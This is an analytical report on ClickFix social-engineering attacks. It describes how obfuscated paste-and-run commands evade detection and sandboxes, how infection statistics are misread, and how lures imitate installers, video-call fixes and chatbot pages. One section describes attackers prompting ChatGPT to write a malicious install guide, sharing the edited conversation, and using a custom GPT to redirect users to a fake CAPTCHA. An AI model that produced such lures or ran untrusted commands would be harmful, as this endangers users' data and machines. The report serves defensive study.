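In an obfuscated version, the capitals are random and one instruction has a long, nonsensical name that contains the abbreviation for "download" and the attackers' domain. The command extracts both by counting letters, then joins them. A specialist could work this out with some patience, but anyone else would probably read the name without noticing the domain.

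Another version splits the domain in two and stores the halves under the labels "ZillowID" and "Check". Software that searches for the complete domain won't find it, and the labels look like details of an identity check to a person who skims the line.

Most obfuscation is probably meant to evade security software. Recorded Future says that random capitals and shortened options defeat tools that search for exact words such as "Hidden". A different group's pages, which imitated the marketing company Birdeye, contained a programmer's note in Cyrillic script saying that the code should help get past Cloudflare's automated analysis. The note is about the web page's code, not the pasted command, but it suggests that the programmer was worried about automated detection.

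Obfuscation also tends to make code harder for people to understand. Nguyen (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked people to predict the output of short programs obfuscated to different degrees. They generally took longer and made more mistakes on the obfuscated programs. In JavaScript, the task became steadily harder as obfuscation increased. The Python results were less consistent, and people sometimes did as well on code with renamed identifiers as on the original, or slightly better. Experience in a language helped mainly with programs in that language, so a good Python programmer may have only a modest advantage when judging a PowerShell command from a web page.

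Nguyen's task was harder in one way than the victim's, because a person can refuse to run a command without being able to predict anything about it, and may refuse because they can't read it. For a specialist, obfuscation is strong evidence against a command. Recorded Future notes that one decoding tool in the Mac commands, which turns hexadecimal digits back into text, rarely appears in legitimate troubleshooting, but only someone who has seen legitimate troubleshooting would know that.

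*Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review, reports that novices typically rely on superficial cues, while experts understand how the parts of a system behave. Novices' reliance on such cues makes reassuring comments especially effective in an obfuscated command. Attackers encode the parts that run and leave the comment in plain language, so a novice can read only the comment, which the computer ignores.

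Attackers also put such words in parts of a command other than comments. The Zillow operators ended one command by storing a label that resembled a version number and contained the name "Zillow". Microsoft found another command that contained the phrase "Microsoft Defender Services Secure Access". Detection software can search for these phrases, as it can for the verification labels.

The attackers' use of built-in programs causes trouble for both human readers and security software. CyberProof, a security company, describes a 2026 attack in which one line in the Run dialog stored login details, fetched a file and ran it, using only trusted parts of Windows. Security software can't simply block those programs, because Windows and its administrators need them. A careful user who looked up the programs' names online would correctly learn that Microsoft made them, but wouldn't learn what the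 command would do with them.

### Why expertise doesn't settle what a command will do

Even a specialist who removes every layer of obfuscation from a command may not know what it will do. If the command downloads code and runs it, its effect also depends on the server's reply, which isn't in the text and which the attackers can change at any time.

An analyst at the security company CybelAngel encountered a fake CAPTCHA while checking a defaced website. CybelAngel's *How ClickFix Uses Fake CAPTCHAs to Compromise Users* analyzes the resulting Mac command in detail. The command identified the visitor as a Mac user, quietly fetched a script, ran it, and printed a false message that the check had succeeded. Similar commands have often delivered Atomic macOS Stealer, but the analyst could not tell from the command's text which malware would arrive, because that was "entirely determined by the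 server's response".

A command can become harmless or harmful without any change to its text. The original ClickFix command stopped working when its payload server went offline. In May 2025, Microsoft began following a campaign that normally delivers Lampion, a program that steals banking details. The pasted command started a chain of three scripts and a restart but didn't deliver Lampion, because the attackers had disabled the line that would have downloaded it. They could presumably have restored that line without changing the command.

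Opening the web address to check what is there can mislead even a careful person, because the server can identify what is making the request and change its response. OnSecurity demonstrated that a server can show a harmless script to a web browser and send a different one to a command-line tool. CybelAngel submitted the address it was examining to two analysis services. One was redirected to Google's home page and reported nothing wrong, and the server refused the other. The selective servers in the August 2026 Mac operation had a similar effect, and Microsoft found that one of their decoys was a freight company's page.

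ThreatDown's better advice is to download the script, read it, and run it only if you trust it. This works only if the user can read the script and runs the saved copy, because downloading it again could return a different script. A person who could read install.sh would have found the password theft, but the script then downloaded a compiled program, which almost nobody can read directly.

ErrTraffic makes inspection harder still. Its download links contain a token that the server cancels after one use, so someone who tries to fetch the file to examine it might find that the link no longer works.

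Running the code on an isolated test machine can also mislead. In ClearFake's campaigns of May 2024, the pasted script fetched a second script, which fetched a third. The third tried to read the computer's temperature and quit if it got no reading, as happens on many of the virtual machines that analysts use for testing. A specialist who tested the command on one of these might have watched it stop and concluded that it was harmless. On a real computer, the third script went on to a fourth, which was encrypted and led to Lumma Stealer. Lumma then brought in further malware, and Proofpoint counted five families that could follow from the one pasted command.

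### Knowing enough to refuse

A reader can often tell from a command's text that it runs unknown code, though perhaps only the attackers can know what that code does. Anyone who works out that TA571's command downloads a file and opens it can tell this much, and so can a specialist who glances at the end of ErrTraffic's line.

Knowing that a command runs unknown code is often enough to justify refusing it. The code can do anything the user could do on that computer, and in return the user gets to see a web page or a document. With so little to gain, refusing would make sense even if most such commands were harmless. The user doesn't need to identify the malware, decode the string or estimate the odds very carefully.

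"Never run code you don't understand" is far too strict as a general rule. Hardly anyone reads an application's code before installing it. People rely on where the software came from, and that usually serves them well.

Readers can avoid this problem with a narrower rule, which is to refuse a command when the reason given for it doesn't call for new software. A CAPTCHA never calls for new software, so the reader can refuse without understanding the rest of the line. The rule can't settle the case where the stated reason is a missing extension, because installing one does mean adding software. The reader then has to judge who is asking, and the command's text helps little because attackers can put any names they like in it.

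Although a download in a command is a reason for suspicion, a command without one can also be malicious. In the fake Fortinet check that Hutchins analyzed in 2025, the browser stored the malicious archive, disguised as an image, before the victim pasted anything. The command only had to find a file on the victim's computer, so a reader who searched the command for a web address could have found none.

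## How often people run the command and what the counts show

In early 2025 Microsoft was finding thousands of devices a month on which someone had run a pasted command, even though a reader who understands very little of such a command can often find a reason to refuse it. Microsoft didn't say how many people saw the same instructions and left the page, so nobody can work out from this count how often people fall for the attack. The other well-known ClickFix statistics have the same gap. Most measure how common the attack is, which is easily mistaken for how well it works.

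### What the main figures count

Most of the figures people quote come from Microsoft and ESET, a Slovak antivirus company. Microsoft (2025) gave one in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, and ESET (2026) updated the others in its latest half-yearly threat report.

| Figure | Who counted, and when | What they counted | Out of what, or compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands a month | Microsoft, early 2025 | Devices on which a user ran the command | Not published |
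| 47% | Microsoft, 2025 report | Attacks that began with ClickFix | Attacks in notices from its Defender Experts team |
| Nearly 8% | ESET, December 2024 to May 2025 | Detections of fake CAPTCHA pages | All the attacks its products blocked |
| Up 517% | ESET, December 2024 to May 2025 | Detections of fake CAPTCHA pages | The previous half-year |
| Up 108% | ESET, December 2025 to May 2026 | Detections of fake CAPTCHA pages | The previous half-year |

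Only the figure in the first row counts people who ran a command, and it is the vaguest of the five. In the same article, Microsoft wrote that campaigns were "targeting thousands of enterprise and end-user devices globally every day". If "thousands" means anything from 2,000 to 9,000 in both places, dividing the first-row figure by this one gives a rate between 0.7% and 15%. That range also assumes that both counts cover the same machines over the same months, which they probably don't, and Microsoft doesn't define what it means to target a device.

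The 47% is a share of the attacks that Defender Experts, Microsoft's threat-hunting team, reported to its customers over a year. Phishing came second at 35%, followed by password spraying (trying common passwords on many accounts) at 10%. The team may never see an attack that an email filter stops, so a technique that often gets past filters will make up a larger share of the team's reports than of the attacks people face.

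Another table in the same report, covering the cases that Microsoft's incident-response team investigated, gives very different figures. It has no separate row for ClickFix. Social engineering accounts for 10% of the cases, phishing for 6%, and drive-by compromise, in which a visit to a web page starts the attack, for 4%. Even if all of these were ClickFix attacks, ClickFix would account for 20% of the cases.

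The two tables can both be right. Many ClickFix infections steal some passwords and never grow into an incident that needs outside investigators. Others may be counted in a different category, because an attack in which a criminal buys stolen passwords and logs in with them is listed under "valid accounts" (11%). The team also found no entry point in 20% of its cases. So "47% of attacks" is accurate only when the full phrase is quoted, and even a figure covering every attack in the world wouldn't show how many people refused the command.

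ESET's figures measure users' decisions even less directly. They count detections of the web page, under the name HTML/FakeCaptcha. If ESET's software blocks the page, the user never gets to judge a command. ESET thinks the true prevalence is higher, because it counts the pasted commands, later scripts and payloads under dozens of other names.

The 517% rise in ESET's detections shows that attackers put far more ClickFix pages in front of its customers, or that ESET became better at recognising them. ESET describes the detection as "virtually nonexistent" a year earlier, so the rise started from a very low base.

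These numbers tend to change as other companies repeat them. CybelAngel calls the 108% a year-over-year rise, and Arsen, which sells phishing simulations, writes that attacks surged by 517% "in 2025 alone". Both percentages compare one half-year with the half-year before it. ESET notes that detections in early 2026 were still below the level of the first boom, so they had fallen compared with a year earlier. If that is true of the half-year totals, detections must have dropped by more than half in the second half of 2025 before they doubled again. Changes in the attackers' activity could easily explain such swings, but changes in people's ability to judge commands probably don't.

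Each company also sees mainly the attacks on its own customers. Slovakia, a country of five to six million people, supplied 7% of ESET's detections in early 2026, second only to Japan, presumably because ESET has so many customers in its home country. KnowBe4's *ClickFix Social Engineering is Now the Leading Malware Delivery Method* (2026) quotes ReliaQuest's researchers as first seeing the technique reach Macs between March and May 2026, about a year after the Spectrum campaign, which Microsoft had already documented.

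### The conversion rate of nearly 60%

One published figure looks like a measure of how often people comply. Hudson Rock's *The Industrialization of "ClickFix"* (2025) reported that some campaigns using ErrTraffic, the kit that scrambles web pages, had infected nearly 60% of the visitors who interacted with the lure. Hudson Rock, which tracks infostealers, called the rate unprecedented. Censys repeated the figure when introducing its own study of the kit.

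The evidence is one screenshot of the kit's dashboard, which shows 34 views and 20 downloads, a rate of 58.8%. Hudson Rock says the traffic was low and this was "likely a test campaign".

If the 34 views were a random sample of a campaign's visitors, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 42% to 74%. That range is wide, and it accounts only for sampling error. In a test, some of the views could have come from the seller trying out the buttons, or from one person reloading the page.

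It is also doubtful that anyone counted in the screenshot ran a command. Hudson Rock's table defines downloads as the number of users who clicked the "Fix" button, but its summary describes the same percentage as successful infections. In a paste-and-run attack, that click comes before the victim opens a window, pastes anything or presses Enter. The summary also changes the denominator from all views, which the dashboard uses, to "visitors who interact with the lure", which would be a smaller group. If interacting meant clicking the button, the rate would be 20 out of 20.

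Hudson Rock and Censys disagree about whether version 2 of the kit, the version in the screenshot, had a paste-and-run step. Hudson Rock describes one and prints a short PowerShell command for it. Censys, which had the source code, found the paste mode only in version 3. By default, version 2 offers a fake browser update as a file to download, and its database records page views, clicks on the download button and whether the file was delivered.

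Censys' account is better documented because it is based on the code. Hudson Rock may have seen a different build, since sellers change their products. But the command Hudson Rock published has a placeholder for a web address, so it could be an illustration of the technique rather than something recovered from the kit.

The screenshot also gives Android's share as 36%, and an Android phone has no Run dialog to paste into. According to Hudson Rock, Android users received harmful apps disguised as browser updates, so at least those visitors were offered a download. The operating-system figures should be treated with caution, since Windows has 69% and the two shares add up to 105%. Neither percentage matches a whole number of visitors out of 34 views or 20 downloads.

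The "nearly 60%" figure most likely means that 20 of 34 page views in a small test led to a click on a download button. It isn't a reliable estimate of how many people will run a command. Version 3 of the kit could provide a better estimate, because its pasted command fetches the payload through a link labelled "clickfix" when it runs, and an operator could compare those fetches with page views. Neither company published such figures.

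### How a small share of visitors becomes a large total

A busy attack page can infect many machines even if almost every visitor leaves without running the command. Microsoft thinks that redirects from film-streaming sites may have sent hundreds of thousands of visitors to scam pages in a single day, though ClickFix was only one of several scams on those pages. Dataconomy (2025) reports that about 200,000 people may have been exposed to ClearFake's lures in July 2024. Neither figure comes with a count of the people who ran the command.

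Suppose 100,000 people reach a ClickFix page each day and 0.5% of them run the command. The attackers would infect 500 machines a day, or 5,000 in ten days. That is enough to be reported as "thousands of devices a month", even though 99.5% of the people who reached the page did not run the command.

The same 500 infections could have come from a much smaller and more gullible crowd:

| Visitors | Share who run the command | Infected machines | Visitors who don't comply |
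|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 99,500 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 9,500 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |

An investigator who knows only that there were 500 infections can't tell which row is correct. The rates are invented for illustration, and the real rate could be higher or lower than any of them.

The attack's popularity among criminals doesn't narrow the range much, because the attack costs very little. Recorded Future calls ClickFix a "high-ROI" template, meaning that it returns a lot for what it costs. If an operator paid about $800 for ErrTraffic and made $10 from each infected machine (another invented number), 80 infections, or 0.08% of 100,000 visitors, would cover the price of the kit. The operator would also have to pay for traffic, but could still make money from a page that nearly everybody ignored.

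The 99,500 don't deserve automatic credit for good judgement either. Some closed an annoying pop-up or lost interest in the film, and anyone who left before a command appeared didn't judge one. Others couldn't have followed the instructions because they were on phones or worked for a company that had disabled the Run dialog.

Anyone who wants to know how well people judge commands needs to know what share of those who paste the command then run it, and the published totals are not enough to calculate this. Suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 visitors leave at the first mention of keyboard shortcuts, and the other 1,000 open the Run dialog and paste. If 500 of those press Enter, the attack works on 0.5% of visitors but on 50% of the people who had the command in front of them. If only 510 people paste and 500 press Enter, the attack still works on 0.5% of visitors, but the second rate is 98%.

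The totals also cannot show which of the four steps of judgement failed. The count of 500 victims would be the same whether 400 of them or only 100 never noticed that they were pasting a command.

Detailed forensic work doesn't necessarily show whether a user read a command before running it. The security company Rapid7 investigated an infected machine and recovered browser history showing that the user had searched for something related to the tax on used iPhones and opened a page on that subject. The machine then ran a PowerShell command just over 50 characters long that fetched a script from a bare IP address and executed it. The command was short and unencoded, so the user might have read all of it without understanding it, or might not have looked at it. The analysts could trace the route from the search to the command, but browser history doesn't record whether the user read it.

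### Simulations and experiments

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on whether people will run a ClickFix command. Companies sell simulations that employers can use on their own staff, but results from those appear to be unpublished too.

Beauceron Security's *Beauceron Launches Industry-First ClickFix Phishing Simulations* describes a product with five templates and a landing page modelled on the attackers' pages. The product records who clicks the link and who then clicks the copy button. Any published results would have the same weakness as the ErrTraffic figure, because a person can click "copy", see the command when they paste it, and decide not to run it. Arsen offers fake document-sharing prompts and imitation security alerts from Google and Microsoft. It says that learning to recognise the attack makes staff much harder to fool, but gives no numbers.

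Phishing researchers have data that is missing for paste-and-run attacks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which over 19,500 employees received simulated phishing emails, so they knew how many people had the chance to fail. Beauceron Security's *New Research Shows Why Employees Click On Phishing Emails* describes a survey in which 6,293 employees at 257 organisations explained why they had clicked on a simulated phishing message. Their explanations may be unreliable, since people often make their motives sound more reasonable afterwards, but nobody seems to have asked a large group of people why they pasted a command. Interviews with real victims are at least as scarce.

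The closest experiment is in *User Profiles* (2025), a study of weaknesses in web browsers. It tested whether people would follow a website's steps that gave the site access to their entire disk. The attack uses a symbolic link, which looks like an ordinary file or folder but points to somewhere else on the computer, and the File System Access API, a browser feature that lets a site read and change files once the user has given permission.

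The researchers asked 38 participants to download a questionnaire and upload their responses. Thirty-four downloaded it as a ZIP archive. For the upload, 23 used the File System Access feature, which showed them permission dialogs, and 15 used the traditional upload window. Nineteen people, half the sample, took the risky path of combining the ZIP download with the File System Access upload.

With so few participants, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 65%. The result still shows that an attack that splits a dangerous act into routine-looking steps, as ClickFix does, can lead many people to hand over far more than they probably intended, even when the browser shows permission prompts.

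However, the participants never saw a command. They had also agreed to complete a task for researchers and had good reason to expect the steps to be safe, unlike someone who lands on a strange page while looking for a film. That difference alone could make the study's 50% much higher than the rate on a real attack page, so its closeness to Hudson Rock's 58.8% doesn't mean it supports that figure.

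### Why people run the command

Without such studies, it is unclear whether the victims could not understand the command, did not look at it, or understood it well enough and trusted whoever supplied it. Analysts often do not separate these explanations. ThreatLocker, a security company, combines the first two when it writes that the user pastes the text "without seeing or understanding the complete command".

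Different explanations for the counts require different remedies. A plain-English description of the command could help someone who can't read PowerShell. It wouldn't help someone who doesn't look at the screen, and it would do little for someone who already knows the command installs something and wants it installed.

Most victims almost certainly could not understand the command they ran. Few people can decode an obfuscated command, and ThreatLocker argues that employers can't reasonably expect every employee to learn. But most people who closed the page must also have been unable to understand the command. If nearly everyone in both groups was unable to read it, that inability can't explain why only one group ran it.

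A count of infections by level of experience would be better evidence. If administrators and programmers who saw the lure complied much less often than other people, understanding would probably be part of the reason. Even then, something other than their ability to read code might have protected them. The CybelAngel analyst who met a fake CAPTCHA could analyze the command, and later did, but recognized the attack because it asked them to open Terminal, which no real CAPTCHA needs. A novice who had been told about that clue could use it just as well.

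One possible explanation is that people ran the command without looking at it. This fits the fake CAPTCHAs that copy the command silently and describe the remaining steps as keyboard shortcuts. Mette Luntama of the training company Hoxhunt suggests in *What Is a ClickFix Attack?* that users may take the prompt for a normal part of their work. Hoxhunt gives no figures for this, but the explanation requires few assumptions about the victims, who need not have formed any opinion about the command.

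Failing to look at the command can't fully explain why people run it, because the attackers' reassuring labels would be pointless if nobody looked. The attackers seem to expect at least some people to glance at it.

Some victims may understand the command and run it because they trust the source. This is most plausible when the page openly asks them to run a command that is supposed to repair something. They may know they are about to run code, expect the repair to involve a download, and believe the notice comes from Microsoft or their employer. But they may understand the command only loosely, knowing that it installs software but not what the software is.

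This explanation fits fake CAPTCHAs poorly, because a visitor who understood the command would see that it had nothing to do with proving they were human. Trust can still matter, but probably earlier, by making the visitor think the command isn't worth reading.

A person can also read a command carefully and still run a different one, as with the fake Fortinet check. The University of Florida's *ClickFix Attacks* warns that the command a page copies may differ from the one it displays. A victim who is caught this way has wrongly assumed that the clipboard held what the screen showed. That assumption is nearly always correct, and none of the three readings describes this mistake very well.

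The readings can also all be true of the same person. Someone who knows that they can't read PowerShell gains little by studying the command, so they judge the page instead, and if the page looks right they press Enter without reading the command. It makes little sense to ask whether that person failed to understand, failed to look or trusted too much, because all three contributed.

The best explanation for why the silent fake CAPTCHAs work is that people don't look at the command. For many of the repair notices, it is that people trust a page they shouldn't. Being unable to read the command probably matters mainly because it makes people rely on the page. These explanations rest on how attackers built the lures, not on victims' reports.

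A workplace simulation could test fairly cheaply whether people run these commands because they don't look at them, don't understand them, or trust the source. The pasted command would be harmless and would report back when it ran, and the employer would record how many people opened the page and how many of those pressed Enter. The designers could randomly vary one thing at a time. Some employees would get a command hidden behind a label, and others would see the same command in full. Some would also see an accurate sentence in plain English about what it does. If showing the command in full was enough to reduce the number of people who pressed Enter, many of them had not been looking. If the number fell only when the plain sentence was added, they had been looking but could not understand. If neither change made much difference but replacing the employer's logo with a stranger's did, people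 were judging the source and paying little attention to the command.

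## Attacks where running a command is normal: installers, support calls and chatbots

A person who knows that no real CAPTCHA needs a terminal can refuse a fake one without reading the command. That rule doesn't help software developers installing tools, because the genuine instructions often involve pasting a line of code into a terminal. It also has limited use for someone getting technical support or asking a chatbot how to free up disk space. Attackers have imitated all three situations, and some of their targets use commands every day.

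### The one-line installer

Developers often install a program with a one-line command. The command uses curl, a standard download tool, to fetch a script from the program's website. It then passes the script to a shell, the program that carries out commands typed in a terminal, and the shell runs it immediately. Programmers call this "curl to bash", after bash, a common shell. Push Security's *InstallFix* lists Homebrew, Rust and Bun among the many popular tools that people install this way, and says that senior engineers used to scold beginners for doing it.

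As with the Spectrum command, the line doesn't show what the script will do. Push Security writes that the whole arrangement rests on "trust the domain". The user has to judge where the command came from rather than what it contains.

Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code, is installed this way. In March 2026, Push Security reported that attackers had copied its installation page almost exactly, including the logo and sidebar, but replaced the commands. Push Security named the technique InstallFix. *InstallFix* (Walton, 2026), a later article for the security company Expel, confirms that the genuine command also downloads and runs code.

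| | Genuine command | Fake command for Macs | Fake command for Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code comes from | claude.ai | An unrelated domain, hidden in Base64 | A domain called "update-version", with "claude" in front |
| What happens to the code | It runs at once | It runs at once | It runs at once, in mshta |
| What the user gets | Claude Code | An infostealer | An infostealer called Amatera |

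A developer who refused every command that runs unseen code would also refuse the genuine one. The fake commands are dangerous because an attacker controls the server.

Push Security says that a visitor couldn't tell the pages apart without carefully reading the address inside the command, but the commands it recovered were a little easier to spot. The address in the Mac commands was encoded, so the visitor couldn't read it, and a genuine installer has no good reason to encode it. The Mac commands also made curl skip its usual check of the server's identity. The Windows command used mshta, which isn't a tool for installing programs. Someone with the genuine command beside them would have noticed the difference at once, but a person installing Claude Code for the first time has never seen the genuine command. An experienced developer has probably seen many ugly install commands and may not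 be suspicious of another.

The address bar was sometimes a better clue. Some fake pages had plausible addresses containing "claude-code-install", but others had a string of letters that looked random. Victims could miss this partly because the attackers reached them through Google ads, and search engines often hide the first part of an address. The ad appeared above the genuine result. The other links on the fake page led to the real site, so a victim could go on to install Claude Code properly and never learn that the first attempt was an attack.

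Rapid7's *ClickFix Phishing Campaign Masquerading as a Claude Installer* (2026) describes a cruder version. On 9 April, someone at a Rapid7 customer used the Run dialog to start mshta with a file called "claude.msixbundle". The .msixbundle extension is for Windows app packages, which mshta can't install. Walton explains that mshta skipped the genuine parts of the package and ran a script the attackers had put among them, much as it did in the August 2024 case.

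A Windows specialist could have seen from the command alone that mshta isn't normally used to open that type of file. Most other people would have seen the word "Claude" and a file type that suits an installer. A good web developer who works on a Mac might well miss the mismatch too, since knowing how to program doesn't mean knowing what mshta does.

InstallFix accounted for 13% of the malware incidents Expel saw in March 2026, and Expel counted 46 web pages with malicious copies of Anthropic's instructions. Rapid7 saw only a small group of cases. Neither company says how much programming experience the people who ran the commands had.

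### Repairs during a video meeting

When the sound fails in a meeting, people expect to try whatever someone suggests. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes how attackers used this expectation against someone at a financial technology company. Inman and Hernandez work for Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. Mandiant suspects that the group it calls UNC1069 is North Korean.

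The attackers wrote to the victim from a cryptocurrency executive's hijacked Telegram account. After some friendly conversation, they sent a link for booking a 30-minute meeting, which led to an imitation of Zoom on their own server. The victim reported seeing a video of another company's chief executive that appeared to be a deepfake, although Mandiant couldn't recover evidence to confirm this. The page then faked a problem with the victim's audio and supplied commands to fix it.

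The Mac version had seven lines. Six called Apple's own tools for describing hardware and checking for updates. The third line downloaded and ran a script from the attackers' server. The attackers had put the words "audio" and "fix" in the web address, so the line resembled the ones around it. The Windows version had six lines, and the third was again the malicious one.

These commands aren't obfuscated. A cautious person who looked up the first two lines of the Mac version would find real Apple programs and might reasonably stop there. A specialist would have a better chance of spotting the attack, because a line that sends a download straight to a shell stands out among hardware checks, and the domain had no connection with Zoom or Apple. Another clue, in the Windows version, was "setx audio_volume 100", which looks as if it turns up the sound but only stores a value under a name. Still,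 the specialist would have to notice these clues during a meeting, with an important person apparently waiting.

Arctic Wolf, another security company, investigated a similar attack on a North American cryptocurrency firm in January 2026. Arctic Wolf's *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings* attributes the attack to BlueNoroff, a North Korean group that steals money. The attackers posed as a lawyer and arranged the meeting about five months ahead. Eight seconds after joining, the victim saw a notice saying that Zoom's software development kit (SDK) was out of date.

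The page showed some harmless diagnostic commands. When the victim copied them, the page instead put similar harmless lines on the clipboard with a PowerShell download in the middle. One line opened Zoom's genuine developer documentation. The last two lines cleared the screen and closed the window, and the victim later saw a message that Zoom had updated successfully. As with the fake Fortinet check, the displayed text differed from the copied text, but an expert could still have caught the download by reading what they pasted.

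Arctic Wolf identified 100 further targets, of whom 45% were chief executives or founders and 80% worked in cryptocurrency or related investment. These figures show whom the group wanted to rob, but they are a poor guide to who ran the command, because the investigators identified the targets from pictures and videos on the attackers' server. The attackers had taken some of the pictures from public profiles, and the fake meeting page began recording a visitor's webcam before it showed any command.

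The best-documented expert victim is Jason Saayman, lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library for communicating with servers. According to The Hacker News (2026), Saayman wrote that the attackers had posed as the founder of a well-known company and tailored their approach "specifically to me". They invited him to a real Slack workspace with the company's branding and channels full of LinkedIn posts, then to a Microsoft Teams call, where an error message appeared.

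The attackers used their access to publish two malicious versions of Axios. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* reports that both stayed up for about three hours and that people normally download the library over 300 million times a week.

Saayman clearly understood software, but the attack on him may not have been paste-and-run. heise online's *Fake Teams Update* describes a prompt to install an update, which could have been an ordinary file rather than a pasted command. The case shows that an expert can accept a false reason for running a program, but not that Saayman misjudged a command.

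Criminals have built similar attacks around job offers and investment talks. Terefos (2025), in *Under the Pure Curtain*, analyzed a ClickFix campaign that used fake job offers and led to an eight-day intrusion. Moonlock's *Fake VCs target crypto talent in a new ClickFix campaign* describes attackers who posed as investors, approached cryptocurrency workers on LinkedIn and sent them to fake Zoom pages. Moonlock wrote that the methods strongly resembled UNC1069's but left the attribution open.

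People have more to lose by refusing in these cases than with a fake CAPTCHA. A job applicant who refuses to fix their audio may think they will lose the job, and may also feel rude. People could therefore run a command despite serious doubts about it.

### Commands on a chatbot's own website

On 5 December 2025 the security company Huntress investigated a Mac infected with Atomic macOS Stealer, the malware from the Spectrum campaign. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* traces the infection to a Google search for how to clear disk space. A ChatGPT conversation and one with Grok, another chatbot, appeared near the top of the results, each on the chatbot's real website. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, read its numbered steps and pasted the command into Terminal.

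The attackers had produced the conversation themselves and published it with ChatGPT's sharing feature. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a similar conversation that posed as an installation guide for OpenAI's Atlas browser. The attackers prompted ChatGPT to write the guide, removed the earlier exchanges that would have looked suspicious, and bought a Google ad to bring people to it.

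The guide was labeled at the top as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and an anonymous person. Kaspersky thinks a careful user would realize from this that the guide wasn't official, while someone less used to AI might not. The label is easy to misunderstand, though, because the reader has to know that the person asking the questions can largely dictate the answers.

Huntress writes that the attack had "no red flags" and was indistinguishable from real help. A Mac specialist who repeated the search and ran the command on a virtual Mac disagreed. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) lists several signs:

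- The command was mostly Base64, but the word "curl" was still readable.
- The script asked for a "System Password:", whereas the real prompt says only "Password:".
- The real prompt displays a small key symbol, which the false one lacked.
- The password appeared on the screen as the user typed it. Terminal normally shows nothing.

Only the first of these signs was visible before the user pressed Enter. Recognizing them also takes regular use of Terminal, and someone who has to search for a way to clear disk space probably doesn't use it regularly. Huntress' description may therefore be fair for ordinary users, but it exaggerates how well the attackers disguised the command.

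Clearing disk space, like passing a CAPTCHA, doesn't require new software, so a command that downloads something is suspicious, but only readers who knew that curl downloads things could notice this. Readers who couldn't understand the command could still read the plain-English claims in the conversation that it "safely removes" files and "does not touch your personal data", and doing so must have seemed like the responsible thing to do.

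Attackers have also used pages that people make with a chatbot and then publish. In February 2026, the research group Moonlock Lab found malicious Terminal instructions on a public artifact, a page created with Anthropic's Claude and hosted on claude.ai. *ClickFix* (Wardle, 2026) presents this as language models naively spreading an attack. Push Security describes it as user-generated content that benefited from the domain's reputation, which seems closer to what happened, since visitors came through an ad and didn't have to ask Claude anything. The page had over 15,000 views before it was removed, but nobody has said how many viewers ran the command.

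In September 2026 attackers used a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6". A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and can share with others. Keverenge (2026) reports in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* that this one gave nearly the same answer to everything. It claimed that ChatGPT was having availability problems and offered a link to a "backup domain". The link opened a Google Sites page made to look like a Cloudflare check, with instructions to copy and run a command. OpenAI reportedly removed the GPT on 25 September, and researchers found another from the same campaign two days later.

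This chatbot sent people to a familiar fake CAPTCHA rather than supplying the command itself, so the old rule about terminals still works well here. It is also uncertain how many infections the chatbot led to. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Huntress as saying it handled at least 40 incidents from the Google Sites domain and confirmed that two came through a custom GPT. Others may have come the same way without leaving proof, or the attackers may have had more effective ways to bring in visitors.

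### What the product's name adds

A shared chatbot conversation gives attackers a genuine web address, as Google's scripting service did for some fake CAPTCHAs. The address shows which company runs the website, but not who wrote the instructions. People have had to make this distinction for most of the web's history, on sites such as Google Docs, but a shared conversation makes it harder because ChatGPT really did write the words.

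The name also makes the command seem normal, because many people ask chatbots for technical help and often get commands that work. Huntress argues that the attack combines trust in the search engine, the website and the format of the conversation with the habit of copying commands from such places. An attacker using a fake CAPTCHA has to persuade visitors that pressing Windows+R is part of proving they are human. This isn't necessary on a page that looks like a chatbot's answer, because the user came for instructions.

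A new product's name also attracts people who don't yet know where to find the genuine version. Someone who heard about Claude Code yesterday will probably search for it, and four in five of the ClickFix lures that Push Security intercepts reach people through search engines.

All this makes it likely that the name helps, but nobody has measured by how much. Measuring this would require showing the same command to similar people on chatgpt.com and on an unfamiliar site. Advertisements or high search rankings also brought visitors to the conversations, and would have done the same for almost any page.

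A user who trusted ChatGPT could also have easily checked the apparent endorsement by pasting the command into a new conversation. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether the Atlas instructions were safe to follow, it answered that they weren't. But the shared page gave users no reason to check, since it looked as if ChatGPT had already approved the command.

### Does technical skill protect people?

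The companies that study these attacks disagree about who is most at risk. Trend Micro tracked ads that imitated at least six brands, including the coding tools Codex and Cursor, and argued that the ads reached technically proficient users, who are more likely to run commands without suspicion. But Push Security says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* that AI tools have made command-line installation normal for people who lack the experience to tell a legitimate command from a malicious one. Malwarebytes is also mainly concerned about non-specialists in *Fake Claude Code install pages hit Windows and Mac users with infostealers*.

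Wardle, who writes security tools for Macs, thinks experienced Terminal users are unlikely to fall for ClickFix, but adds "right!?" and a nervous emoji.

These are opinions about plausible victims, and none is backed by a count of victims by experience level. The campaign behind Push Security's remark is particularly weak evidence about how people judge commands, because its pages led to a fake download site that delivered an ordinary program file.

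ThreatLocker's *Why ClickFix is so effective against security-aware users* makes the stronger claim that the habits security training encourages make the attack more effective. It argues that cautious people are less likely to ignore a message about a failed security check, so they stop and follow the instructions carefully. It adds that opening a window and pasting a line seems more deliberate and transparent to them than clicking on an unknown download.

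This could well be true of someone who has learned to distrust attachments and links but has never heard of ClickFix. It is hard to believe of someone who knows that web pages shouldn't ask users to run commands, which is what ThreatLocker recommends teaching. "Security-aware" could describe either person. Security awareness also differs from technical skill, since an accountant may have much better security habits than a programmer.

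ThreatLocker does not show that security-aware people are especially exposed, because it does not compare how often they and other people comply with the same page. Its main example is an August 2026 attack that began on a hacked business website, but it does not report how much the user knew. ThreatLocker also sells software that blocks programs after a user has made a mistake, so it has an interest in the idea that even careful users will make one.

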